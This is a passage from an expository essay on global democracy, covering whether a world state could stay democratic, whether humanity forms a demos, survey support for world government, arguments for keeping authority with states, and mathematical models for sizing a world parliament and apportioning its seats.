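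All this shows only that a democratic world state is possible, and Koenig-Archibugi later studied whether one would last. Kant feared that a world state would become a "soulless despotism", and later critics have predicted tyranny or world civil war. In *The Universal Republic*, Koenig-Archibugi used lasso, a machine-learning method that picks out the variables that best predict an outcome, to find what predicts how long democracy survives. His data covered the geography, economy, culture and society of most countries over 120 years. He then gave the model the characteristics of a single country containing the whole world. According to his summary for Democracy Without Borders, *A democratic global polity is more feasible and desirable than many think*, the world state would have a rather high chance of staying democratic, about the same as the average for countries that have been democratic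 at some point since 1900.

This is better evidence than an appeal to Kant, but the model is based on ordinary countries, which all had neighbours and far fewer than 8.3 billion people. The average is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it includes democracies that collapsed, such as Germany's in 1933. Some Germans escaped abroad, and foreign armies eventually removed the dictatorship, but if a world democracy collapsed, there would be no other country to flee to and no outside army to intervene.

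### Whether humanity could be a demos

Many sceptics think the world lacks a demos, a group of people able and entitled to govern itself democratically. John Stuart Mill thought free government could hardly work in a country of several nationalities, because people who lacked fellow-feeling, and especially those who shared no language, could not form the common public opinion that representative government needs. Scharpf's more recent requirement of a shared "we-identity" is similar.

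List and Koenig-Archibugi think the debate has focused too much on who belongs to a demos and too little on what a demos must be able to do. Neither of the usual tests of membership guarantees that the members can govern. The people affected by a decision may disagree too much to settle on any policy, and people who share an identity may have no coherent view of the issue.

They therefore start from the idea of an agent, meaning anything that has beliefs and preferences and acts on its beliefs to satisfy its preferences. A group can be an agent if it has suitable rules and procedures, as a company or a well-functioning state does. Strangers in an underground carriage are not an agent, though they could become one if they organised themselves. On this account, a demos is a collection of people who have a proper claim to decide together and who could be organised democratically to function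 as a state-like group agent. They need not share a culture or already have a state.

The population of a stable democracy passes this test easily, and Yugoslavia's population failed it as the country broke up. List and Koenig-Archibugi think the EU's population has moved closer to passing, though they accept that observers disagree about whether a European demos exists. For issues of global reach, they regard all of humanity as a candidate demos.

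The definition explains how Switzerland can be a demos with four national languages. It is harder to apply to people who have never had common institutions, because we have to judge how they would behave if they had them. List and Koenig-Archibugi ask whether there is a feasible route from present circumstances to a working democratic organisation, and reasonable people could disagree widely about the answer for the world. Shared institutions may help build the capacity, but they do not guarantee it, since Yugoslavia had them for decades and still broke up. Shared culture could also matter in practice if people need it to act together. Sceptics would have to show that they do, and India is evidence that they don't.

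The political philosopher Laura Valentini reaches a compatible conclusion in *No global demos, no global democracy?*. She distinguishes four possible meanings of that slogan, each with its own idea of a demos, and argues that none is a reason to abandon global democracy as an ideal.

### Public support for a world government

Both supporters and opponents of world government tend to assume that most people are against it. Ghassim and Pauli tested this with surveys of more than 42,000 people in 17 countries, which together contain just over half the world's population. They ran the main surveys in 2018, 2019 and 2021, and randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the proposal. In the first, people read only about a "world government". In the second, it would be democratic, with people everywhere represented through "free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation".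 In the third, it would have power over global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, and national governments would handle everything else. The fourth combined the second and third. People answered on a six-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no middle option.

| Version of the proposal | Support, each country counted equally | Support, countries weighted by population |
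|---|---|---|
| World government, no further description | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

The bare idea failed to win a majority in 11 of the 17 countries. The full version won a majority in every country except the United States, where 55 per cent opposed it. Support was only 56 per cent in Russia and 58 per cent in Argentina, but 75 to 82 per cent in seven countries as different as Egypt, India, South Korea and Hungary. Support tended to be higher in populous, poor, less free and less powerful countries. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people in rich countries may fear global redistribution. A majority in favour of redistribution is the kind that Madison's argument does least to rule out.

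The 21-point jump between the bare idea and the full version shows that people react strongly to what a world government would be like, and suggests that many had not thought much about it before. The question did not mention taxes or lost votes, or ask whether people would obey a world parliament that overruled their own. The population-weighted figures also need some caution, because China and India account for about two-thirds of the weight, but only some 2,300 people answered there, divided among the different versions. Koenig-Archibugi, who welcomes the findings, accepts that many people might change their minds after considering the implications, and that supporting an idea in a survey is much easier than campaigning for it.

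A worldwide election has been tried once, on a small scale. In 2000 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, let internet users anywhere elect five of its directors online, one for each region of the world. About 158,000 people registered, roughly 76,000 completed the steps needed to vote, and about 34,000 voted, or around one in 10,000 of the world's internet users. The African seat attracted 130 votes. ICANN dropped public elections for its board two years later. Domain names interest few people, so a parliament with power over taxes would surely draw more voters, and the election showed that a single vote could be run across the whole world.

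## The view that authority should stay with many governments

Many people who favour close global cooperation want it to rest on agreements between separate states. Some of them think states represent people better than a world body could, while others care more about having somewhere to go if a government turns bad. A worldwide vote may be possible, and most people may like the idea of a democratic world government, but neither would show that states should hand their authority to one.

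### A society of peoples

The best-known philosophical account of a world of separate peoples is John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999). Rawls defined a people as a population with its own government, common sympathies and a shared idea of right and wrong. He imagined each people sending a representative to a meeting where nobody knew how large, rich or strong their own people was. The representatives would reject any rule that let one people lose so that another could gain, since their own people might be the one that lost. Rawls thought they would agree on independence and equality for every people, the keeping of treaties, no war except in self-defence, basic human rights, and a duty to help societies too poor or disordered to govern themselves decently.

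Rawls thought peoples could set up organisations to cooperate on matters such as trade. But he agreed with Kant that a world government would become either a global despotism or a fragile empire, with regions constantly fighting for their freedom.

His scheme suits a world that disagrees about values. He was willing to treat some peoples without liberal democracy as equals, provided they respected basic human rights, had no aggressive aims and consulted their main groups before making law. A world parliament elected by equal individual votes would impose the liberal idea of representation on them. The drawback of his scheme is inequality between persons. If each people has one vote, as in the United Nations General Assembly, an Icelander has more than 3,500 times the voting weight of an Indian.

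Thomas Nagel, another American philosopher, argued in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that people owe each other economic justice only when they live under the same sovereign. A state forces its citizens to obey laws made in their name, so it has to justify to them the inequalities those laws produce. Treaties are bargains between governments, and nobody makes them in the name of all humanity. On this view, Canadians owe Kenyans help in an emergency and respect for their rights, but have no duty to build a common government that would even out incomes between the two countries.

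Nagel's argument assumes there is no worldwide coercion. *No global demos, no global democracy?* gives a counterexample from the political theorist Arash Abizadeh, who points out that border controls restrict the freedom of everyone in the world. The British political philosopher David Miller replies that a border only prevents people from doing one thing and does not force them to do another. Valentini answers that tax laws also "prevent" people from keeping their income, and few would exempt tax laws from democratic control. Abizadeh's point seems right to me, but it would support only a global say over borders, which is far less than a world government.

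### Trust and a common language

Miller's main objection is that democracy needs trust. Losers accept a vote more readily when they expect the winners to treat them fairly, and he thinks such trust requires "sufficient convergence of interests and belief" among the people who vote together. Kymlicka adds that most people can argue about politics comfortably only in their own language, so he expects educated elites to do most of the talking in a debate that crosses many languages.

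India and Switzerland show that a democracy can work without a common language, though both leave many decisions to states or cantons where most people share one. The lack of trust is harder to answer. Valentini imagines a democratic world climate organisation that votes to hold polluters responsible, and so orders the United States to take in millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. She expects the United States would refuse, and concludes that global democracy is infeasible now, though she keeps it as an ideal.

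She doubts that voters need to feel strong solidarity, since large democracies already consist mostly of strangers. Survey evidence supports her. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2004) cites surveys from 70 countries in the 1990s, in which 47 per cent of people identified mainly with their locality or region, 38 per cent with their country and only 15 per cent with their continent or the world. National democracies evidently work without being most people's first loyalty, so a world democracy might too, though it would still need enough loyalty for people who lose votes to obey its decisions.

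### Unequal stakes

In *Global Democracy* (2019), a textbook case study from Oxford University Press, Christiano argues that equal votes could be unfair even if people trusted each other. He holds that equal votes treat people as equals only if they have roughly equal stakes in the whole set of issues they decide together. Citizens of one state usually do, because nearly all their basic interests depend on its laws, and someone with little at stake in farm policy may have a great deal at stake in schools. Stakes differ much more across the world. Trade, for example, makes up 10 to 15 per cent of some economies and 60 to 70 per cent of others.

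A hypothetical world has two countries, each with an average income of $10,000. Their common assembly proposes a 10 per cent levy on the value of all trade to pay for sea defences worth $300 to each person.

| | Inland country | Trading country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 60 million | 40 million |
| Trade as a share of the economy | 15% | 65% |
| Cost of the levy per person | $150 | $650 |
| Net effect per person | $150 gain | $350 loss |
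| Net effect on the whole country | $9 billion gain | $14 billion loss |

If everyone votes for their own interest, the levy passes by 60 to 40, although it costs the two countries $5 billion more than it brings them. Weighting each person's vote by their country's dependence on trade would give the trading country 74 per cent of the votes, and the levy would fail.

Valentini accepts that stakes differ and concludes that people should have a say in proportion to their stakes. But stakes are difficult to measure. If the sea defences were worth $400 to each person, the inland country would gain $15 billion and the trading country would lose $10 billion. The levy would pass if votes were weighted by those gains and losses but would still fail if they were weighted by trade, so whoever chose the measure would in effect decide the outcome.

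Valentini thinks it is sometimes clear that one people has more at stake than another, as Bangladeshis plainly do compared with Britons in climate policy. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, disputes even this example, arguing that Bangladeshis may want a lower limit on warming but that both peoples have an equal long-run interest in what the limit should be. If he is right, climate policy is one of the few subjects on which equal votes across the world would be fair.

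Lefkowitz also thinks Christiano skips the prior question of whether people need common laws at all. If two countries can avoid harming each other by limiting their dealings, justice does not require them to share a legislature. Countries can limit trade with each other, but they cannot avoid sharing the atmosphere. The philosopher Cindy Holder objects in *Democratic Authority from the Outside Looking In* (2011) that Christiano seems to give the ties created by a state priority over similar ties created by other institutions. A miner, for instance, may depend more on a foreign company's decisions than on her own government's.

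Limiting a world parliament to a few global matters makes Christiano's test harder to pass, because the fewer issues it decides, the less chance there is that a large stake in one will balance a small stake in another. A world government with wide powers might pass more easily, but it would be more dangerous in other ways.

### Missing parties, media and associations

Christiano's other main objection, besides the risk of persistent minorities, is that global politics largely lacks the organisations that link citizens to government, such as parties, unions, campaign groups and news media. Without them, he expects elites to rule a world assembly almost unchecked, with only limited monitoring by a few groups whose concerns are mostly Western. He notes that even the European Union has no continent-wide mass party.

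The European Parliament's record only partly supports Christiano. Moravcsik found that its members cooperate across borders in party groups and usually vote along party lines. But he also described its elections as apathetic, with voters choosing national parties on national issues. So a parliament can produce cross-border parties among its members without producing them among voters, who are Christiano's concern.

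In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* (2016), Christiano would keep states as the building blocks of world politics for now. He gives three reasons: states are the best means people have yet found of holding power to account, they have taken centuries to develop systems of rights and justice, and democratic states can represent their members abroad. He would have governments work together on a short list of duties, including keeping peace, relieving severe poverty and protecting the environment, through treaties that each could normally refuse to join.

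Their right of refusal would have limits. A government could reject a carbon tax because it honestly thought tradable permits would work better, as long as it proposed a workable alternative. If it denied that humans are changing the climate, or simply hoped to benefit from other countries' cuts, the others could pressure it and in some cases coerce it. Christiano also wants fair bargaining, with each country's power roughly proportional to its population and its stake in the outcome. He admits that rich countries now have far more than their share, though poor ones can gain some power by negotiating as a bloc.

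The other governments would have to judge whether a refusal was reasonable, and they would find it much easier to punish Iceland than the United States. In the long run, Christiano hopes for more centralised democratic institutions, perhaps a federal world state, but he thinks an attempt within the next two centuries would defeat its own purpose. His main reason is that nobody yet has the information needed to combine so many states into one just and accountable system.

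### Holding international bodies to account without elections

States that keep their authority still need organisations to carry out their agreements, and voters cannot remove the officials who run them. Grant and Keohane build on Keohane's point that officials can be accountable without elections. They distinguish accountability to the people a decision affects from accountability to those who delegated the power. A national election provides both, but in world politics the two can conflict. For example, the World Bank speaks of empowering the poor, but Grant and Keohane note that its senior officials have had to resign after seriously antagonising the United States government.

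They describe seven mechanisms that already operate in world politics. These might work as follows for an agency that collected a carbon tax under a treaty.

| Type of accountability | Who applies it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Senior officials | Dismiss staff or cut their pay |
| Supervisory | Member governments | Give the agency's managers orders |
| Fiscal | Governments that fund it | Demand reports and withhold money |
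| Legal | Courts | Rule that officials broke the law |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Take their money elsewhere |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Refuse to cooperate |
| Public reputational | The wider public | Damage its good name |

By this measure, bodies such as the World Bank are probably among the most accountable powers in world politics, because governments supervise and fund them. Only their peers and their reputation hold great powers accountable to outsiders, and these checks did not stop the United States from invading Iraq in 2003. A world government could face even fewer checks, because it would have no peers and, if it raised its own taxes, no outside government could withhold its funds.

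Moravcsik's demand that critics compare international bodies with real democracies also supports leaving those bodies unelected. Democracies often keep decisions away from voters on purpose. They use experts to approve medicines, courts to protect minorities, and independent agencies to resist lobbies that care more about an issue than the general public does. If most democracies have an independent central bank, he argues, an international one is not undemocratic merely because nobody elects it.

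Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik, in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, go further and argue that international bodies can make national democracy work better. For example, a treaty could help a government overcome a coal lobby that is blocking a carbon tax most voters want. They accept that international bodies may reduce direct participation. Treaty commitments may also be hard to undo. A parliament can usually change its own central bank's mandate, but changing a treaty takes the agreement of other governments, and in the European Union it takes the agreement of every member state.

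Unelected bodies need some reason why others should obey them. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) propose a standard between the consent of states and full global democracy. An institution should not persist in violating basic human rights. It should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and it should act in line with its own rules and goals. It should normally have the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. It must also give outsiders enough information to judge whether it meets these conditions and to challenge its goals.

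In the 1990s, the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq, then under sanctions, sell oil to buy food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle, and the main charge against the United Nations was that it had ignored its own accountability procedures.

Christiano objects that the standard does not explain why anyone should obey a decision they think is wrong, because even if an institution usually does good, people could follow its good orders and ignore the rest. Lefkowitz answers that people are biased in their own favour, so they may treat each other more justly by obeying a reasonably impartial law than by trusting their own judgment. That gives the coal miners a reason to pay a carbon tax they oppose, but only if they can tell that the agency is less biased than they are. Buchanan and Keohane's demand for information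 is meant to help them judge this.

### Governments that do not represent their people

Representation through states works only if states represent people. Buchanan and Keohane point out that many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights. When such a government signs a treaty, its consent cannot make the treaty legitimate, because "there is no legitimacy to transfer". Rawls excluded governments that violate basic human rights from his society of peoples, but most global problems need action before those governments change.

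Consent can be weak even when the government is democratic. A small country that stays out of the World Trade Organization is at a serious disadvantage, so its decision to join is hardly voluntary. Its citizens may have voted for the party that appointed the minister who sent the negotiator, but that gives them only slight influence over the negotiations. A government also tends to take one position abroad, so miners who oppose its support for a carbon tax are not represented in the talks. Lefkowitz concedes that a global democracy might give such minorities more of a hearing.

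Undemocratic governments are a problem for a world parliament too. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a global federation built from existing states would inherit their illegitimacy. A parliament could leave out countries without free elections, but then it would not represent the people who live in them. Neither a world parliament nor a system of many governments can properly represent people in a dictatorship until they can vote freely.

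### Somewhere else to go

People who cannot change their government can sometimes move to another country. In an essay for the Cato Institute, Somin opposes world government because it would take away the choice between sovereign governments, and he defends free trade and a strong presumption of open borders for the same reason. He thinks moving, which he calls voting with your feet, is often a better way to choose a government than voting at the ballot box. One vote almost never changes an election, so voters have little reason to inform themselves, while a family deciding where to live gets what it chooses and so has a strong reason to learn about its options.

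Separate governments also compete for investment and skilled workers, which Somin thinks restrains their taxes and encourages them to copy successful policies. People under bad governments can see better ones, as East Europeans did before communism fell. Somin cited the 15 per cent minimum tax on multinational companies as something a world government might impose, and he expected the tax to struggle without such a government. Britain, Japan and most of the European Union have since adopted it, so governments can limit competition among themselves while remaining separate.

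Somin's greatest fear is a world dictatorship. He writes that a 1 per cent risk of dictatorship each year adds up to a 37 per cent chance over a century, but 37 per cent is the chance of escaping it (0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37). The chance of dictatorship is therefore about 63 per cent, which strengthens his argument. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance over a century would be a little under 10 per cent. Somin suspects the true risk would be above 1 per cent, because much of the world's population is poor and has little experience of democracy. Koenig-Archibugi's model of democratic survival gives a more hopeful forecast.

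How long a dictatorship would last matters as much as how likely it is to begin. If dictatorship had a 2 per cent chance of ending each year, and democracy a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, the world would spend about a third of its time under dictatorship in the long run. If the yearly chance of ending were 0.25 per cent, that share would be 80 per cent. Somin argues that a world dictatorship would be less likely to end because it would have no outside army to remove it and no freer neighbours to inspire its subjects. He adds, following the economist Bryan Caplan, that new technology might help rulers to live longer, watch their subjects and choose loyal successors. But dictatorships can also fall from within, as Portugal's did when its army rebelled in 1974. Somin puts the chance that a world government would become totalitarian within a century or two at far below half.

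The American economist Robin Hanson warns in *Beware Competent World Govt* that a competent world government with bad goals could be worse than the corrupt or incompetent one most critics fear. He thinks present forms of government would manage the world too badly for a world state to last long. Futarchy, a system he invented, might do better. People would choose measurable goals, and betting markets would predict which policies would achieve them. A world futarchy whose goals were to preserve itself and keep its residents happy might succeed in preventing any rival from arising, even as its culture drifted towards extinction. No country has tried futarchy, so the scenario is speculative. But Hanson's point applies to any effective world government, because if it pursued the wrong goal, no independent society would be left to pursue a better one.

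### How much exit and cooperation separate states provide

People are much less free to leave their country in practice than in Somin's argument. By the United Nations' count, about 304 million people, or 3.7 per cent of humanity, lived outside their country of birth in 2024. Many others would move if a richer country let them in, but a delta farmer whose land floods, for example, has no right to settle anywhere abroad. The people who most need to escape are often the least able to, because they are poor or because their own government stops them.

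Somin concedes that a world government might open borders that national governments now close. He doubts that it would, since many governments also restrict movement inside their own territory. He would rather expand migration rights through national laws and treaties, which would let people move and still leave them a choice of governments. But voters in rich countries have resisted this for decades, so most people cannot rely on moving abroad for protection. Leaving has still protected millions who escaped persecution, and a world government would put even their refuge at risk.

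Nobody can move away from a warming climate, however, so some problems require governments to act together. Somin thinks a few large powers can do this without a common government. The United States, China, India, Japan and the European Union produce most of the world's greenhouse gases, and each would know that an agreement might collapse if it cheated. He cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which greatly reduced the pollution that damages the ozone layer, and the trade agreements that lowered tariffs after the Second World War.

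Governments have had less success with climate change. They have negotiated over it since the early 1990s, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half in that time. Replacing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer was cheap compared with replacing fossil fuels. The trade system is fragile too. In 2019, the United States disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals body by blocking new judges. Christiano, who wants to keep authority with states, accepts that rich democracies have fallen short on emissions, farm subsidies and aid because they favour their own citizens. He thinks this bias can change, and notes that some countries give much more aid than others.

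An agreement among the largest emitters might cut emissions faster than a treaty that needed nearly 200 signatures. But the talks would exclude Bangladesh, which has one of the largest populations at risk from rising seas.

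## How many seats a world parliament would need, and how countries would share them

How much Bangladeshis could achieve in a world parliament would depend on how many seats it had and how countries divided them. If 1,000 seats were divided strictly by population, Bangladesh would have about 21. Madison thought a legislature must be large enough to guard against "the cabals of a few" and small enough to avoid "the confusion of a multitude". Since the 1970s, political scientists, economists and physicists have tried to turn this advice into a formula. For 8.3 billion people, their formulas give anything from about 2,000 seats to more than a billion.

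### The cube-root rule

The best-known formula sets the number of seats at the cube root of the population. Taagepera (1972) derived it in *The Size of National Assemblies* from the number of conversations a representative has to keep up with. He called each pair of people who could talk to each other a communication channel. A town with 100 politically active people has 4,950 channels. The number grows roughly with the square of the population, so a discussion among everyone soon becomes impossible.

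An elected representative has to hear from her constituents and follow what happens in the chamber. Let P be the number of politically active people and A the number of representatives. An average constituency contains P/A active people, including the representative, so she has P/A − 1 channels to constituents. The chamber contains ½A(A − 1) pairs of members. Taagepera counted all of these pairs as channels for every representative, because each representative takes part in some discussions and listens to the others.

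He then assumed that a representative works best when she divides her time equally between constituents and colleagues, and that every channel takes the same amount of time:

P/A − 1 = ½A(A − 1)

Under this rule, 55 politically active people would have five representatives, each with ten channels to constituents and ten in the chamber. For chambers of more than about 20 members, the number of seats (A) is very nearly the cube root of twice the number of politically active people (2P). If half of a country's people are politically active, the number of seats is therefore about the cube root of its population.

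For 8.3 billion people, the cube root rule gives about 2,025 seats, or one member for every 4.1 million people. The number of seats does not depend much on how many people are active. The rule would give about 1,600 seats if only a quarter of humanity were active and about 2,550 if everyone were.

Taagepera compared his rule with the assemblies that existed around 1965, which ranged from 32 members in Gambia to 3,040 in China, and found that their sizes followed it fairly well. Borghesi, Hernández and colleagues later found about the same pattern in elected bodies from town councils to national chambers (*Universal size effects for populations in group-outcome decision-making problems*, 2018). Estonia has used the rule on purpose. When it became independent in 1991, Taagepera, who was born there, recommended a parliament of about 100 members. The cube root of the population was 97 counting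 only citizens and 114 counting all residents, according to Inside Science's *Math Could Help Set Right the Sizes of National Legislatures* (2021). He settled on 101 to avoid tied votes, and said that being 20 per cent off would make no difference to how well an assembly worked.

The equal division of time is a reasonable guess. Taagepera had considered minimising the total number of channels instead, but that would have produced an assembly of one or two people. He said that his argument was not a proof. The fit with real assemblies is also weaker evidence than it seems. The model fits the large assemblies of communist countries only if 215 per cent of their people are politically active, which Taagepera explained by saying that each person had several political roles. He also saw no clear difference in size between assemblies that represented people and assemblies that rubber-stamped decisions.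 If parliaments that do not represent anyone follow the rule equally well, the rule may have little to do with good representation.

### Two routes to a square root

The physicist Giorgio Margaritondo argues in *Size of National Assemblies* (2021) that Taagepera's derivation is mistaken because it compares one representative's constituents with the channels of the whole chamber, although a single member does not take part in every conversation between her colleagues. Margaritondo gives each member half a channel per colleague, or about A/2 in total, where A is the number of members. Setting this equal to P/A, the number of active constituents per member, makes A the square root of 2P, which is the square root of the whole population if half the people are active. The world parliament would then have about 91,000 members, each representing about 91,000 people. Counting a full channel for each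 colleague would reduce it to about 64,000 members.

Taagepera defends his model by arguing that representatives also monitor how their colleagues deal with one another, which he added to the model in a 1989 book chapter. Margaritondo finds it unrealistic to suppose that members follow each other's private conversations. A diligent member of a 100-seat chamber might know roughly who was bargaining with whom, but a member of a 2,025-seat chamber would have about 2 million pairs of colleagues to follow and about 2 million active constituents to hear from. Nobody could do either, so under both versions of the model, members of a world parliament would have to leave this work largely to parties, committees and staff.

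In *On Robust Constitution Design* (2001), the economists Emmanuelle Auriol and Robert Gary-Bobo conclude that the number of representatives should grow with the square root of the population. In their model, representatives are a random sample of the population, and their job is to report what people want. More representatives give a more accurate picture, but each one has a cost.

A simplified version shows where the square root comes from. With n representatives, the average harm to each person from misjudging what people want is c/n, where c is larger if people's wishes vary more. All N people suffer this harm, so it comes to cN/n in total. If each representative costs F, the full cost to society is

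cN/n + nF

This is lowest when n is the square root of cN/F. A country with four times as many people should therefore have twice as many representatives. Auriol and Gary-Bobo (2012) propose this rule in *On the Optimal Number of Representatives*.

A larger population makes it worth paying for more seats and the accuracy they bring, because a mistake of the same size harms more people while an extra seat costs the same. This is true even though a random sample of 1,000 measures opinion about as well in the whole world as in one city. A random sample of 91,000 would measure world opinion to within about a third of a percentage point, compared with about two points for a sample of 2,025.

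Real representatives are not a random sample, and Auriol and Gary-Bobo acknowledge that their model leaves out how elections work. It also leaves out debate, since its members only report their preferences. The drawbacks of extra representatives are also hard to measure. In *The More the Merrier*, their VoxEU summary for a general audience, they report that countries with more representatives than their formula predicts tend to have more red tape and corruption. They suggest that more lawmakers make more laws, which create more openings for lobbying and bribes. But corruption could also increase the number of seats, because corrupt politicians have good reason to create them for their friends.

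### A parliament of more than a billion

Some questions parliaments face have a correct answer, such as whether a carbon tax of $50 would cut emissions by a tenth. In *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress*, Revel, Lin and Halpern (2021) ask how large a parliament should be if its only aim is to get such questions right. They assign each person a competence, the probability of voting correctly, and assume that society can identify and seat its most competent people, who then decide by majority vote.

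Their proof compares a chamber with an odd number of members to one with two more. The newcomers can change the result only if the existing members are split by a single vote. They then correct a wrong decision if both of them are right, or overturn a right one if both are wrong. The chamber should keep growing as long as a correction is more likely than a new mistake, even though each new pair is less competent than the members already there.

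When competence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, this process stops between about 17 per cent (3 − 2√2) and 50 per cent of the population. For the world, that means between 1.4 billion and 4.15 billion members. Revel and her colleagues suspect the true figure is close to a quarter, or about 2.1 billion.

The result is correct, but it is little help in deciding how many seats a parliament needs. In the same model, the thousandth most competent person on Earth would be wrong about once in 8 million votes. A chamber of the best 1,001 people would practically never make a mistake, and the next billion members would improve it too little for anyone to notice. They are worth adding only because the model treats them as free. The model also assumes that people make mistakes independently. If most members believed the same false report about the tax, adding more of them would not help.

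Magdon-Ismail and Xia (2018), in *A Mathematical Model For Optimal Decisions In A Representative Democracy*, show how much depends on cost. In their model, voters form groups and each group chooses one representative. Suppose voters' chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 0.99, so that the average voter is right slightly less than half the time. A referendum with many voters would then almost certainly reach the wrong decision. But if voters formed groups of five and each group sent its most competent member, those representatives would be right about 82 per cent of the time on average, and a majority of them would almost certainly be right.

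If voting costs the same however many representatives there are, the best group size has an upper limit, so the number of representatives grows in proportion to the population. With groups of five, a world of 8.3 billion people would have 1.66 billion representatives. But if the costs grow with the number of representatives and the benefits grow with the population, the best number of representatives can grow only as fast as the logarithm of the population. The natural logarithm of 8.3 billion is about 23, so the same sort of model could give a few dozen members or more than a billion, depending on the costs.

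### Why the answers differ so much

The table applies these rules and two fixed ratios to 8.3 billion people. Madison defended one of these ratios, one member for every 30,000 people, for the early United States House of Representatives.

| Rule | Seats | People per seat |
|---|---|---|
| Cube root of the population | 2,025 | 4.1 million |
| One seat per million people | 8,300 | 1 million |
| Square root of the population | 91,000 | 91,000 |
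| One seat per 30,000 people | 277,000 | 30,000 |
| Most accurate chamber, if seats are free | 1.4 to 4.15 billion | 2 to 6 |

The models give different seat numbers partly because representatives do different work in them. In Taagepera's model, members spend their time talking, and each new member makes the chamber harder to follow, so he wants few of them. In Auriol and Gary-Bobo's, members report preferences and cost money but do not hinder each other. In Revel's, members vote without talking or costing anything, so there is hardly any reason to stop adding them. A real parliament has to debate, so a good model would have to include the time debate takes. If every member of a 2,025-seat chamber spoke for ten minutes on the carbon tax, the debate would last 42 eight-hour days. With 91,000 members, it would last more than five years without a day off.

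The difference between the cube root and the square root is also smaller than it looks in the table. A square-root rule describes how quickly a parliament should grow with its population, but the number of seats also depends on the constant by which the square root is multiplied. The figure of 91,000 assumes the constant is one, which would give the US House more than 18,000 members. Margaritondo suggests that dividing by 30 would bring the House down to about 600, and the same division would give the world about 3,000 seats. Auriol and Gary-Bobo recommended about 890 seats for a European Union of 490 million people, whereas the plain square root is about 22,000. Scaling their 890 seats by the square root of population would give the world about 3,700.

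Curves fitted to existing parliaments give similar numbers. Margaritondo fitted Taagepera's data without assuming a cube root and found that the best curve was 0.10 times the population to the power of 0.45, which implies about 2,900 seats for the world. *Maximal modularity and the optimal size of parliaments* (Gamberi, Förster and colleagues, 2020) models a country as a network of social ties and looks for the number of constituencies that best keeps connected people together. Its curve for European lower houses has an exponent of 0.44 and implies about 3,900 seats.

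A range of roughly 2,000 to 4,000 seats therefore seems sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The estimates all rely to some extent on the sizes of existing parliaments, which may not be the best sizes. The estimates are also very imprecise. Margaritondo gives the power in his formula an uncertainty of 0.03 either way, and that alone could put the world figure anywhere from about 1,500 to 5,800. He considers it an illusion that such formulas can find the best size accurately.

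A world parliament of about 3,050 members would have the same number of people per seat as India's lower house has now. It would be slightly larger than China's National People's Congress, which meets in full for only a week or two each year and leaves most of its work to a standing committee of fewer than 200. A world parliament would probably also have to do much of its work in committees. Adding members would make constituencies smaller, but may not make members more accountable.

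### Four ways to share the seats

However many seats there are, countries have to agree on how to divide them. They could give every state the same number, share seats strictly by population, or compromise through degressive proportionality, which gives larger countries more seats in total but fewer per inhabitant. A fourth method, which the British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946, gives each country votes in proportion to the square root of its population.

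The table shows how many seats India (1.48 billion people), Germany (84 million) and Malta (about 570,000) would get in a 1,000-seat chamber that included all 193 members of the United Nations. The degressive formula used here, one of many, gives every country one seat and shares out the other 807 by population.

| Method | India | Germany | Malta | Seats per person in Malta compared with India |
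|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal seats per state | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 2,600 times as many |
| Strictly by population | 178 | 10 | 0.07 | The same |
| One each, the rest by population | 145 | 9 | 1 | 19 times as many |
| Square root of population | 46 | 11 | 0.9 | 51 times as many |

Strict proportionality treats individuals equally, but it would give India and China together about 35 per cent of the seats and leave Malta without one, so Malta would have to share a member with its neighbours. Even in a chamber of 2,025, about a third of the world's countries would be too small to earn a full seat. Their governments would have little reason to join unless they received more seats than their populations earned, which is the practical argument for degressive proportionality. That argument doesn't establish how many extra seats they should get. Giving each country three guaranteed seats, for example,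 would reduce India's total from 145 to 78 and raise Malta's from one to three.

Federations often represent both people and states by having two chambers. In the United States, each state has House seats according to its population and two senators whatever its size, and a law needs the approval of both chambers. A world parliament could do the same, which would protect small countries from large ones but make it much harder to pass a carbon tax.

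### Penrose's square-root weights

Penrose derived his square-root method from the principle that everyone in the world should have the same chance of deciding the result, though it looks like another compromise. It applies when each country's delegation votes as a bloc, following the majority of its own people. The method is unrelated to Auriol and Gary-Bobo's square root, which concerns the size of the chamber.

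Suppose that everyone in a country votes yes or no, and that each person is as likely to choose one as the other. One person's vote decides the national result only if the other votes are tied. With four other voters, 6 of the 16 possible combinations are ties. With 2m other voters, the probability of a tie is

(2m)! / (m! × m! × 2²ᵐ)

which is close to 1/√(πm) when m is large. In a country of N voters this is about 0.8/√N. If everyone could vote, one person would have about a 1 in 950 chance of deciding the result in Malta and a 1 in 48,000 chance in India. India has about 2,600 times as many people as Malta, but each Indian's chance is only about 51 times smaller, because 51 is the square root of 2,600.

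A person's vote decides the result in the world chamber only if it decides her country's position and her country's votes then decide the outcome. An Indian is 51 times less likely than a Maltese to decide her country's position. If a delegation's chance of being decisive is proportional to its votes, India therefore needs 51 times as many votes as Malta to give each of their citizens the same influence. Votes in proportion to population would give Indians too much influence, because their delegation would be 2,600 times as powerful as Malta's.

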